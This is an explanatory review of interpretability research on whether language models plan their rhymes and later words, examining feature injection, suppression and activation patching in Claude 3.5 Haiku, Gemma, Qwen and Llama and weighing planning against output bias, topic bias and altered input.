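# Whether injected or suppressed planning features show planning or only biased output

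## What the experiments change, and what planning and biased output each predict

A language model is a program that continues a text, one small piece at a time. In research on these models, planning means that the model represents a word it has yet to write and uses that representation to choose the words that come before it. A model could instead write each word as it comes and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Since 2025, several groups have tested for planning by changing the numbers inside a model before it begins a line of verse or an answer to a question, then reading the result. Often the text then ends in the word the researchers had in mind. They may have changed a plan, or they may only have made that word more likely, which would reveal little about how the model writes when nobody interferes.

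### How a model writes, and what researchers change in it

Models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. A lookup table turns each token into a list of numbers. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind Claude, Gemma, Qwen and Llama, works these lists over, and a final step gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again with the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product,

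p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

where the upright bar means "given". The procedure has no room for a draft. Unless a model writes its plan out as text, it must hold any later word in the numbers that it computes along the way.

The model computes its activations layer by layer, and an activation is the list of numbers at one token and one layer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, distinguishes attention layers, which move information between tokens, from MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") layers, which process the information at a single token. Attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones. A change made at the end of a couplet's first line can reach the end of the second line by two routes. Later tokens may attend directly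 to the altered activation, or the change may alter only the next word, after which the model continues from a different beginning with no lasting trace of the target word (the word the experimenter wants to see).

Single numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because each has many unrelated functions. Researchers therefore train a separate network to break activations down into features, components that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit". A transcoder is a network of this kind that predicts one MLP layer's output from its input, using a long list of features, most of which are zero on any given text. A cross-layer transcoder also uses the input of one MLP layer, but its features help predict the outputs of that layer and all later MLP layers.

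A feature has a strength, which varies from token to token, and a fixed direction, which is the pattern of numbers it adds to the activation. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, change a feature by adding the difference to the output of its layer:

new output = old output + (new strength − old strength) × direction

Suppression sets a feature's strength to zero or below. Lindsey and colleagues usually set it to a negative multiple of the original value. Injection raises the strength of a feature or switches on one that was silent. In their simplest demonstration, which involves no verse, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from 2024, completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The researchers suppressed the features for Texas and injected features for California, which they had found using the same sentence about Oakland.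 The model then wrote "Sacramento". This shows that the model identifies the state as a step toward naming the capital. But the word that changed was the next one the model wrote, so the example involves no planning.

The same arithmetic makes biased output a serious worry. The final scoring step compares the last activation with a stored direction for each token in the vocabulary. If the direction of an injected feature resembles the stored direction for "rabbit", the injection alone raises the score of "rabbit".

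Two other interventions do without features. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to an activation, and they usually obtain it by subtraction. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, gathered 85 first lines for each of ten rhymes, averaged the activations at the same position (the last word of the line, or the line break after it) and computed

steering vector = m × (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme)

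with m set to 1.5. They added the vector at one token only and let the model write on. Activation patching goes further and replaces an activation outright with one from another real run. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ran a model on a first line that ends in one sound, kept its activation at one token and layer, and put it into a run on a first line that ends in another sound. Patching leaves the experimenter no strength to choose, and the model itself has produced the numbers that go in.

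### What counts as planning

Hanna and Ameisen start from the everyday idea of reasoning about the steps that lead to a goal, and reduce it to two conditions that an experiment can check. Given an input of *n* tokens, the model must have a representation of a word or concept *t* that

- causes the model to write *t* at some position *n + k*, with *k* greater than 1 (forward planning);
- causes the model to write a context that "licenses" *t* (backward planning).

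The requirement on *k* means that at least one other token stands in between. The second condition is harder to meet, as their example shows. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That is forward planning, but the word in between, "is", can be supplied without knowing the capital. In "Someone who handles financial records is", by contrast, the right continuation is "an" only because "accountant" comes next. A model whose representation of "accountant" makes it write "an" has planned backwards, if only by one word.

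Maar and colleagues define forward planning as creating, at earlier positions, representations that encode properties of a later goal token, and backward planning as using these representations to generate the tokens in between. They call planning implicit if the representations are in the activations and explicit if the model writes them out. They count planning as successful if the representations help cause the model to produce the goal token and the tokens in between make that token more likely.

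The two sets of definitions have different requirements. Hanna and Ameisen require causation for any forward planning, while Maar and colleagues require it only for "successful" planning. More important, Maar and colleagues require a representation only of *properties* of the goal token. In a couplet, the coming rhyme word will share its sound with the last word of the first line, so a representation of that sound is a representation of a property of the goal. A model could have this representation merely from having read the first line.

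In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) count a feature as planning if its direction points to a later word and if subtracting that direction changes the next token, changes at least one token in between and removes the later word from the text. These criteria require the intermediate words to change but do not establish whether the original ones prepared for the later word, so a feature would also qualify if subtracting its direction only made the line continue in an unrelated way.

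Planning in a fuller sense also involves comparing options and changing the choice when one fails, as a person planning a journey compares routes and picks another when the train is not running. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes a model built to do something like this. It receives possible continuations of the text before it chooses the next word, which the paper calls "a limited form of planning". The paper concedes that some of the benefit may come from the extra computation and not from what the continuations contain. Sceptics whom Maar and colleagues cite argue that a system which spends the same time on every token cannot do principled reasoning on its own. Maar and colleagues reply that people also plan their sentences with simple heuristics, and that a rhyme requires little more. That reply works because none of the definitions requires a model to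 weigh one ending against another or to give up a goal that has become unreachable. Lindsey and colleagues did find features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a couplet, but this does not show that the model compared the two.

### Why it is not enough to read the word out

An easier way to look for a plan is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from an activation, such as the word the model will write eight tokens later. If the probe predicts well, the activation contains that information. Hanna and Ameisen object that this isn't enough to show planning. If a model always writes the same token, or counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict its output far ahead, though neither task requires a plan.

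An activation can also contain information that the model doesn't use. Ma and Rui describe the obvious way this can happen in verse. If the line break attends strongly to the rhyme word just before it, the activation at the line break will contain the rhyme, whether or not any later step reads it from there. They therefore use "planning-compatible representation" for a representation from which a probe can recover the coming rhyme word much better than it can from other positions. They reserve "causally active planning site" for a position where swapping in the activation from a run with another rhyme redirects the text towards that rhyme.

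Ma and Rui found that a probe can read the rhyme at a position that has little effect on which rhyme the model writes. In ordinary prose, a probe that looked eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, where the rhyme word was also about eight tokens away on average, a probe at the line break did far better, and the signal there grew with model size in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. But patching the line break changed the rhyme to match in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. It had little effect on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line, even though the probe had read the rhyme at the line break in them too. The probe results alone would have suggested that these two models also plan their rhymes at the line break.

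Hanna and Ameisen found the same gap outside verse. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduces a new animal. For Llama-3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) between 0.6 and 0.7 in nearly all layers. They then replaced every activation at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In each model they patched, the other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than one case in ten, and the original animal usually remained. This test is limited because the prompt's other tokens kept their activations and may also have encoded the choice. But the wording of the stories gives little sign of planning either, since the model wrote "a small, curious" before "fox", and that phrase would suit many other animals.

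Newer tools describe an activation's contents in plain English, and the same caution applies to them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) obtained a description of a coming "rabbit" from Claude Opus 4.6's activations. They warn that such descriptions can contain invented details, and they checked this one by steering the model.

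### Four explanations of a changed ending

Causal tests are necessary, but a successful one still has four possible explanations. Suppose researchers intervene and the line now ends in their target. Let *w* be any candidate for the next word, let the prefix be everything written so far, and let p(*w* | prefix) be the probability that the untouched model gives to *w*. In three of the four explanations, the intervention multiplies this probability by some factor. The sign ∝ means that the results are then rescaled to sum to 1.

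**Output bias** favours the target and nothing else:

new p(*w* | prefix) ∝ p(*w* | prefix) × *c* if *w* is the target, and × 1 if it is any other word

Here *c* is a constant greater than 1. All other words keep their odds relative to one another, so if "soft" was twice as likely as "bright" before the intervention, it still is. The words before the target don't change to make it fit. The line ends in the target when the sentence happens to allow it, and a large *c* will make the target appear where it doesn't fit, perhaps at the very start.

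**Topic bias** favours everything connected with the target:

new p(*w* | prefix) ∝ p(*w* | prefix) × exp(*b* × association of *w* with the target)

The constant *b* sets the strength of the bias. With "rabbit" as the target, "carrot", "burrow" and "hopping" all become more likely. This explanation is the easiest to mistake for planning, because a line about burrows that ends in "rabbit" looks planned. Words that have no topic, such as "a" and "an", can help distinguish the two. "An" is no closer in meaning to "accountant" than "a" is, so a bias towards the subject of bookkeeping should not affect the choice between them.

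**Planning** favours words that make the target a likely ending:

new p(*w* | prefix) ∝ p(*w* | prefix) × P(line ends in target | prefix + *w*)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new information. Here it gives the probability of the next word given that the line will end in the target. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, built a text generator on the same principle. They left an existing language model unchanged and trained small separate networks to predict, from an unfinished line, whether the finished one would have the right metre, the right rhyme and a proper sentence ending. Multiplying the model's probabilities by the networks' produced lines that met all three demands for 44 per cent of the closing couplets in Shakespeare's sonnets, compared with none for the unaided model.

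One example shows how planning differs from both kinds of bias. The line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables the generator could have written "clear" at once, which is what a push towards that word would have produced. Instead it wrote "pretty", whose meaning has no connection with "clear" here. "Pretty" fills two syllables and can be followed by "clear", which then falls on the tenth.

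A model that plans can only approximate the planning formula. As *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) notes for formulas of this type, the second factor requires a sum over all possible continuations, and their number grows exponentially with length. The formula still provides a usable standard. Suppose the untouched model writes a very large number of second lines, and we keep only those that end in the target. These lines follow the planning formula. If an injected feature works as a plan, the lines written under its influence should resemble them in small words and syntax as much as in subject.

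**Altered input** leaves the writing process alone and changes what it responds to:

new p(*w* | prefix) = p(*w* | prefix, read as if its rhyme were *r′* instead of *r*)

On this account, the intervention has the same effect as giving the model a different first line or a different question. Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme from the last word of the first line in all 23 of their models, and that word sets the sound the next line has to rhyme with. This result does not count against planning, because both a planning model and an improvising one would move towards the new rhyme, and the planning model would also choose intermediate words that fit the new ending. In that case, though, the intervention has changed the task, and any planning the text reveals happened after that change and was not itself altered. The line endings help to detect this. If only the sound has changed, the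 line should end in whichever words with that sound the model usually produces, with no added preference for the injected word. Injecting "green" should then also produce "seen" and "queen".

The token at which an intervention works is further evidence, but it is easy to overrate. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) splits the usual finding into three claims: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the line break before the new line, and features for the planned word are active there. The first claim alone is also consistent with improvisation, because an intervention right next to the word it changes may simply bias the output. Jacopin also injected ten random features into each of three small open models. In ten, nine and six of the trials respectively, the feature gave the largest boost to the word it most promotes when injected at the last token of the prompt.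 This is because any intervention tends to have the most effect just before the output.

An intervention farther from the rhyme gives stronger evidence of planning, provided that its effect lasts until the rhyme. When Jacopin injected a word at the line break in small models and let them write the whole line, the word usually came out first and the rhyme stayed the same, which is output bias. An effect that does last until the rhyme could still come from altered input. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, that copy information from the preceding rhyme word to the line break. That information may be a sound to match, with no word chosen yet.

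The predictions differ as follows. Real interventions may of course mix several of these effects.

| Explanation | Last word | Words before it | Token where the intervention works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output bias | The target, if the sentence happens to leave room for it | Same relative odds as before, unless the target breaks in early | The token just before the target |
| Topic bias | The target or a related word | More words on the target's topic; "a" or "an" and syntax unprepared | Any token that later words draw on |
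| Planning | The target | Words that make the target a likely ending, whatever their topic | A token well before the target, such as the line break |
| Altered input | Any word that fits the new rhyme or question | Whatever the model would write after a different first line or question | The token that carries the rhyme or question, or one that holds a copy |

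## The couplet experiments in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Most later work on planning in verse starts from "Planning in Poems", a case study that Lindsey and colleagues published in March 2025. It centres on a single prompt, which consists of the heading "A rhyming couplet:", the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and a line break. When the researchers took the most likely token at each step, Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

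Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the researchers set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. They expected it to choose the rhyme only at the last word, using two parallel internal paths, one for sense and one for rhyme.

### Features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break

To find these paths, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a map of how features raise or lower one another's activity in producing a given output word. They replaced the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder that has 30 million features. They then traced contributions back from the output word, dropped the features that contributed little and grouped the rest by hand.

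In the graph for "rabbit", features on the token "it" at the end of the first line activated features for rhymes in "eet", "it" or "et". These rhyme features activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the second line began. The word features fed into a group of features labelled "say 'rabbit'" on the last token before the rhyme, six words later.

Lindsey and colleagues treat such a graph as a hypothesis, because it describes the stand-in and not the model itself. The stand-in uses the original model's attention patterns and holds them fixed, so the graph can show information passing from the line break to later tokens but not why those tokens attend to the line break. The graph alone also gives no reason to prefer planning to output bias, topic bias or altered input, since all four are explanations of an intervention's effects.

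### Changing the last word of a fixed line

Lindsey and colleagues then changed features at the line break in the real model. In one setting, they kept the second line through "starving" and recorded what came next. In the other, they removed the second line and had the model write a new one, using 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each last word appeared. Their figures below list only the most likely endings.

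| Change at the line break | Ending after "like a starving" | Last word of a newly written line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22%, addict 3% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2%, "crab, it" 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, regret 2%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6%, bandit 3%, savage 3% | it 30%; gift, bit, hit, lift, swift 1% each |
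| Suppress both, inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |
| Suppress the "it" sound | jaguar 35%, cobra 21%, lamb 5%, dragon 3% | blabber 5%, grabber 4%, bar 3%, lab 2%, ah 2% |
| Suppress the "it" sound, inject "ee" | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% | glee 14%, see 5%, be 3%, happy 3%, free 3%, bee 2% |

Suppression usually meant setting a feature to minus 10 times its original value. For "green" in the fixed line, the researchers used minus 15 times for the suppressed words and plus 15 times the maximum baseline activation for the injected word. For the newly written lines, they used multipliers of minus 10 and plus 5, respectively.

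In the fixed line, suppressing "rabbit" raised "habit" from 19 to 95 per cent. "Habit" still rhymes with "grab it", which is evidence against altered input, at least if the alteration is a change of rhyme. But output bias explains the result almost perfectly, because cutting "rabbit" to about one two-hundredth of its weight and leaving "habit" alone would produce the same ratio between the two. With both words suppressed, the model's output was spread across other endings, some of which kept the sound ("crab, it", "bandit") while others did not ("rat"). Output bias fits this result well enough too, since suppressing the two most likely words leaves only less likely ones.

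In this setting, the "green" injection produced "a starving green", which is barely a phrase. It is the kind of result output bias would produce when the sentence has no proper place for the target. In "gremlin green" and "rat's green", however, the model first supplied a creature for "starving" to describe. This shows a small amount of accommodation (fit between the target and the words before it), which a push towards "green" alone would not produce. Topic bias does not readily explain it either, because gremlins and rats have little to do with green.

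Suppressing the sound features instead cut the "rabbit" and "habit" features to less than a tenth of their usual activation, and the line ended in other animals that do not rhyme. When the researchers added features for the sound "ee", the line ended in "chimpanzee" or "flea". This alters the input by design, so it cannot show whether the model planned or improvised. It does count against topic bias, since the new endings share a sound, not a subject, with the injected features. The drop in the word features is weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method guarantees some effects of one feature on another, and they put most weight on the words the model writes.

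### Moving the intervention from token to token

The researchers next applied the combined intervention (suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" while injecting "green") at one token at a time and recorded the probability that the last word would be "green". The probability rose only when they intervened at the line break, which was also the only token where the planned-word features were active.

The result is evidence against the simplest form of output bias, because the intervention worked several words before the target rather than at the token next to it. Topic bias or altered input could still explain the result, since the model can draw on the line break when it writes later words, and the line break may hold a copy of the rhyme.

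The sweep covers one poem, and Jacopin could not reproduce its main result in small open models. Across seven pairings of four models with open transcoders, the intervention worked at the final token before the rhyme in six cases and one token earlier in the seventh. Intervening at the line break had no effect in any pairing. The injected word became likely enough to change what the model would write in only two pairings.

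None of this shows that the Haiku result is wrong. The models had between 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than Haiku by Jacopin's estimate. Ma and Rui likewise found no clear advantage for the line break over later positions when they probed Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their features differently, tracing them back from a line the model had written, whereas Jacopin searched for features whose directions resemble the stored directions of rhyme words. That search favours features that directly promote a word in the output, which are the most likely to have an effect next to that word.

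Jacopin also complains that the original paper gives neither steering strengths nor baseline probabilities. The complaint is fair for the sweep, but the paper gives both for the other couplet experiments.

### The word "like" and the rest of the line

The evidence so far concerns the last word. To find out whether the planned word also shapes the words before it, Lindsey and colleagues drew a second attribution graph for "like" in "His hunger was like". In this graph, the same "rabbit" features at the line break promoted a group of features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". Such a comparison would lead naturally to a noun such as "rabbit".

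The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features and let the model continue from "His hunger was". It wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". The change begins at "like", three words before the rhyming word. Output bias does not easily explain this, because a push against "rabbit" alone should not change the probability of "like". Altered input does not explain it any better, because the rhyme sound is the same.

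Topic bias is harder to rule out. "Like" has no subject matter, but animals are common in similes, so a "rabbit" feature might favour "like a" through ordinary association rather than planning. The test also covers only one word in one line. Nainani and colleagues, who use this couplet as their motivating example, suggest that a planning representation should influence every token leading to the planned word. A graph for "like" cannot show whether the feature influences the other tokens.

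Without any intervention, only 22 per cent of the newly written lines ended in "rabbit", even though the single most likely continuation did. "Habit" and "it" were both more common. Suppressing "rabbit" cut its share to 2 per cent, as expected, but "habit" also fell, from 34 to 26 per cent, while "it" and a range of rarer endings gained. If the suppression had merely removed the lines ending in "rabbit" and left the others in proportion, "habit" would have risen to about 43 per cent. The clean switch from "rabbit" to "habit" in the fixed line is therefore a poor guide to what the model does when it writes the whole line.

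One of the lines the model wrote under this suppression begins "The rabbit knew". The suppression nearly eliminated "rabbit" at the end of the line, and a plain output bias against the word should have made it less likely at the start too. This is only one example, but it suggests that the feature affects the ending more than the word in general. Either planning or a bias that acts only where a rhyme is due would explain that.

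Injecting "green" gives the clearest evidence against altered input. An injection that only changed the rhyme should spread the line endings over several words. Injecting "ee" did this, with "glee" the most common ending at 14 per cent, followed by "see", "be", "happy" and others. After the injection of "green", 73 per cent of the lines ended in that word and 3 per cent in "sheen". Anthropic points out that "green" does not rhyme with "grab it", so the injected word overrode the rhyme that the prompt called for.

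Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model restructures its line to reach the new word, but the percentages alone do not show this. "Green" can end many English clauses, so an output bias that lasted through the line could often place it at the end. The few displayed lines that ended in "sheen" or "red" also contained "green" earlier, which is what topic bias or a general push towards the word would produce.

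### Twenty-five poems, and the limits the researchers state

To test more than one couplet, the researchers injected the "rabbit" and "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems. The second line ended in the injected word in 70 per cent of cases, but they give no rate for an unrelated feature for comparison. In one poem, the first line was about the moon's "gentle light" and the original second line ended in "night". With "green" injected, the second line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it described "the path of a lone white rabbit".

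The wider test makes it unlikely that the first couplet was a fluke. It also adds to the case against altered input, since the displayed first lines end in "light", "fall", "delight" and "Claude", none of which rhymes with either injected word. It does little to rule out output bias or topic bias. The displayed lines are selected successes, and one of those listed for "rabbit" ends in "hare", a word so close in meaning that a topic bias could easily produce it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later repeated the carrot couplet on Claude Opus 4.6, steering from "rabbit" towards "mouse" at the line break, and succeeded about half the time.

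Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their transcoder lacked features for some planned words, or Haiku doesn't always plan and writes many of its rhymes in some other way. The 70 per cent figure doesn't show which explanation is right, because an injected feature may redirect a line even when the model had planned nothing. Rhyming without much planning is possible. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models 985 first lines of couplets, and the larger models rhymed more than half the time but showed little sign of planning when they rhymed.

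The researchers also selected examples at an earlier stage. Across all the tasks in the study, from arithmetic to medical diagnosis, they found the graphs' explanations satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published cases that worked, which they call existence proofs, and say they make claims only about specific examples. But they settled the labels and groupings of features before measuring the effects of the interventions, so they could not adjust the labels to suit the results.

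The argument is also limited because the "green" feature isn't specific to planning. The researchers found it in a separate poem, where it played the same part as "rabbit" does here, but it also responds to the word "green" in many other contexts, including misspellings. The planned-word features in general seem to be ordinary features for the words concerned, and Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents a word it plans to write much as it represents a word it is reading. They may be right, but then activating the feature at the line break might either set "green" as the ending or act like a mention of green in the preceding text, which would bring the topic into the line without making it a goal. Comparing the results of this injection with those from a prompt that simply mentions green would help to tell the two apart.

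## Suppression: whether the model needs the feature

Injecting "green" at the line break shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to a feature that researchers switched on, but not whether the model relies on such features without intervention. Suppression addresses that question more directly because it acts on a feature that the model activated itself.

### From removal to need

The argument has two premises. First, the feature was active in an ordinary run before the model wrote a particular word. Second, when researchers remove the feature and rerun the model on the same text, the model writes something else. If both are true, the model's writing that word in the ordinary run depended on the feature.

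*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this reasoning to the philosopher David Lewis. On Lewis's definition, an event E causally depends on C if E would have occurred if C had, and would not have occurred if C had not. The ordinary run establishes the first condition, and suppression tests the second. Injection alone does neither, because the injected feature was inactive in the ordinary run and did not contribute to it.

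The two questions are usually called necessity and sufficiency. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) assigns an experiment to each. Putting an activation from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether the original activation was necessary, and putting the normal activation into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often show only sufficiency and then describe the component as *the* mechanism, when other routes might produce the same behaviour. Necessity is also specific to the input. Even if one couplet depended on a "rabbit" feature, the next may not depend on any such feature.

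Researchers also can't show that an ending depends on a feature by showing that each step depends on the one before. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival on the ducking, but the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never moved. In a couplet, "like" might depend on a "rabbit" feature and the ending "rabbit" might depend on "like", but the line might still end in "rabbit" through other words if the feature were absent. To find out whether the ending depends on the feature, researchers have to remove the feature and let the model finish the line.

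### What the switch from "rabbit" to "habit" shows

Suppressing a feature that merely biases the output would also change the ending, so suppression is evidence of planning only if the words before the ending change too.

They could not change in the fixed line. The switch to "habit" there may only mean that "habit" was the next most likely rhyme, so it doesn't show that the model held the word ready as a second candidate. A better test would set both features to zero at the line break. If the model still chose "habit", it could evidently find the word at the end of the line from sound and meaning. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both features, but with large negative values, which could have removed "habit" whether or not the model had held it ready.

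Suppressing the "rabbit" feature also changed the words before the rhyme, from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit". Only the first change, from "like" to "a", requires the intervention, because the model chooses every later word based on the text that now precedes it. Lines ending in "habit" were also among the model's usual outputs. The result is therefore evidence that "like" depended on the "rabbit" feature, but not that the model worked out a new way to reach "habit".

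### Removing a feature or reversing it

Suppose a feature has strength *s* in the ordinary run. Setting it to zero and setting it to minus *k* times its strength give

zero: new output = old output − *s* × direction

negative: new output = old output − (1 + *k*) × *s* × direction

The second removes the feature's contribution and also injects *k* × *s* in the opposite direction. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on Anthropic's method, mostly uses *k* = 1, which subtracts twice the feature's contribution. Most of the couplet experiments used *k* = 10, which subtracts eleven times the contribution, once to remove it and ten more times as injection.

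This weakens the second premise, because a large negative value can overstate how much the model depends on "rabbit". The word might disappear because the intervention pushes the model away from it, even if the line would still have ended in "rabbit" with the feature merely absent. No text could produce the negative value, since the transcoder only gives features strengths of zero or more. One reason to go below zero anyway is that a transcoder captures only part of what the model computes, so setting its features to zero may leave some of the model's representation of "rabbit" in place and understate the model's dependence on the word.

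Zero is not a neutral value for every component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary and lists alternatives, such as the component's average value or its value on another prompt. Mueller makes an exception for units whose default value is zero, which include the sparse features used here.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such choices on one scale. They worked with pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single fact. For a component set to the value *v*, the dose is

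λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

where *m* is the midpoint between the component's values on the two statements and Δ is its value on the other statement minus its value on the present one. A dose of 1 leaves the component as it was, 0 removes whatever distinguishes the two statements, and −1 gives it the value from the other statement.

The same formula can be applied to a "rabbit" feature by pairing the carrot couplet with one where the feature is inactive. Then *m* = *s*/2 and Δ = −*s*, so setting the feature to zero, its value in the other couplet, gives a dose of −1. Setting it to minus 10 times its strength gives a dose of −21. Ahmad and colleagues tried reversals only as large as −7, and found that components stopped responding in proportion to the dose beyond −1.

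### When other components make up for the loss

Suppressing a component can also leave the output almost unchanged even when the model was using it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, tested on 1,209 factual prompts such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. The researchers replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured how far the score of the model's top answer fell. The fall should be at least as large as the layer's direct contribution to that score, because later layers also lose the input they got from it. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller.

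The difference arose because a later attention layer raised the answer's score more than before, and late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

A small example from the paper shows why this misleads. Let the output be *y* = *x* + *f*, where *x* normally equals some value *u* and the backup *f* is normally zero. If *f* becomes *u* whenever *x* is removed, then *y* equals *u* with or without *x*, and someone who looked only at *y* would conclude that *x* did nothing.

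GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, behaves much like this. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it uses three attention heads to write "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the combined damage from removing each group separately. The paper also proves that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model. Its method therefore removes the main components first, then measures how much the effect of removing each remaining component has grown.

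Ahmad and colleagues argue that no backup needs to switch on. In four models from different families, they found components that already opposed the main signal before any intervention, so weakening the signal also weakened the opposition. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 followed a roughly straight line as the signal changed, whereas a backup that switched on would stay flat and then rise. Of those 68, 52 worked against the signal. Both accounts may be partly right. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that when ten heads were removed from Pythia-410M one at a time, the backup response grew and the existing suppression faded almost to nothing.

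On either explanation, a small effect understates what the suppressed feature was doing. Strong suppression may also produce effects that don't occur in any ordinary run. When Ahmad and colleagues used large enough negative values, components that had opposed the original answer changed sign and began to support it.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to planning, because these experiments measured a single output token. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether features compensate for one another as layers do. Ameisen and colleagues' method also holds attention patterns at their ordinary values, so the model cannot compensate by changing them. Their suppression experiments may therefore make the model look more dependent on the suppressed features than it would be if its attention could change.

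Verse provides one case of redundancy. Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens in Gemma-3-27B from attending to the last word of the first line, to the line break, or to both. With both blocked, the model could no longer complete the couplets well. With only one blocked, it still planned well by their measures, but it scored highest on backward planning when both were available. Ma and Rui redirected the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B by replacing the activation at the line break alone, so someone who only blocked attention to the line break could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it.

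These results are compatible. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that the effect of patching a component does not generally limit the effect of removing it, or vice versa. If several components each carry enough information to determine the output, changing one can change the output even though removing it makes no difference. Mueller calls this overdetermination and warns that tests that remove one component at a time will systematically miss such causes.

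### Sorting planning from improvisation in Gemma-2-2B

Nainani and colleagues developed a procedure that uses suppression to label a model's behavior as planning or improvisation. They applied it to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Their features come from sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into features and then use them to rebuild the same activation.

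1. Take the token that the model is about to write, and find the smallest set of features that recovers at least 60 per cent of the original prediction when all others are zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of layer, feature and token.
2. Keep the features whose directions strongly promote some token that the model writes later. Group those at the same layer and token that promote the same later token, which gives about 50 per group.
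3. Subtract a multiple of the group's directions and let the model write on. The group counts as planning only if the next token and at least one in between change and the later token disappears. Then search backwards for the earliest point at which the features have this effect.
4. Repeat the test just before the later token. Features that matter only there count as improvisation.

A case counts as "can't say" if the later token already appears in the earlier text or if the altered output is nonsense. In one such case, suppressing an opening bracket made the model repeat "the" over and over.

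Given the carrot couplet, the instruction-tuned Gemma model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features met the conditions for planning. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last token, where they combined with features for sounds and for compulsion ("had to", "must"). The researchers conclude that Gemma improvised its rhyme, though Haiku had planned one for the same couplet.

They then took 60 short Python exercises that the tuned model solves. The procedure labelled 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The base model solved all 11 improvised exercises but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. The researchers report that it often planned too, but towards the wrong token or towards two at once. In one exercise, suppressing features for a minus sign led the base model to the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction tuning refines planning rather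 than creating it, though the planned exercises may simply have been harder.

The three planning cases described in detail vary in quality. In the best one, the model begins a function with "digits.sort()". When the "sort" features are suppressed, it instead starts a loop that looks for the largest digit. The word "digits" has no special connection with sorting, so if suppression only made the word "sort" less likely, the model should still have begun with "digits".

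In another example, the model writes "sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])", and suppressing features for "1" makes it close the bracket straight after "marks". The altered text is a single closing bracket, so changing the next token automatically changes the tokens in between and removes "1", which means the three conditions amount to one here.

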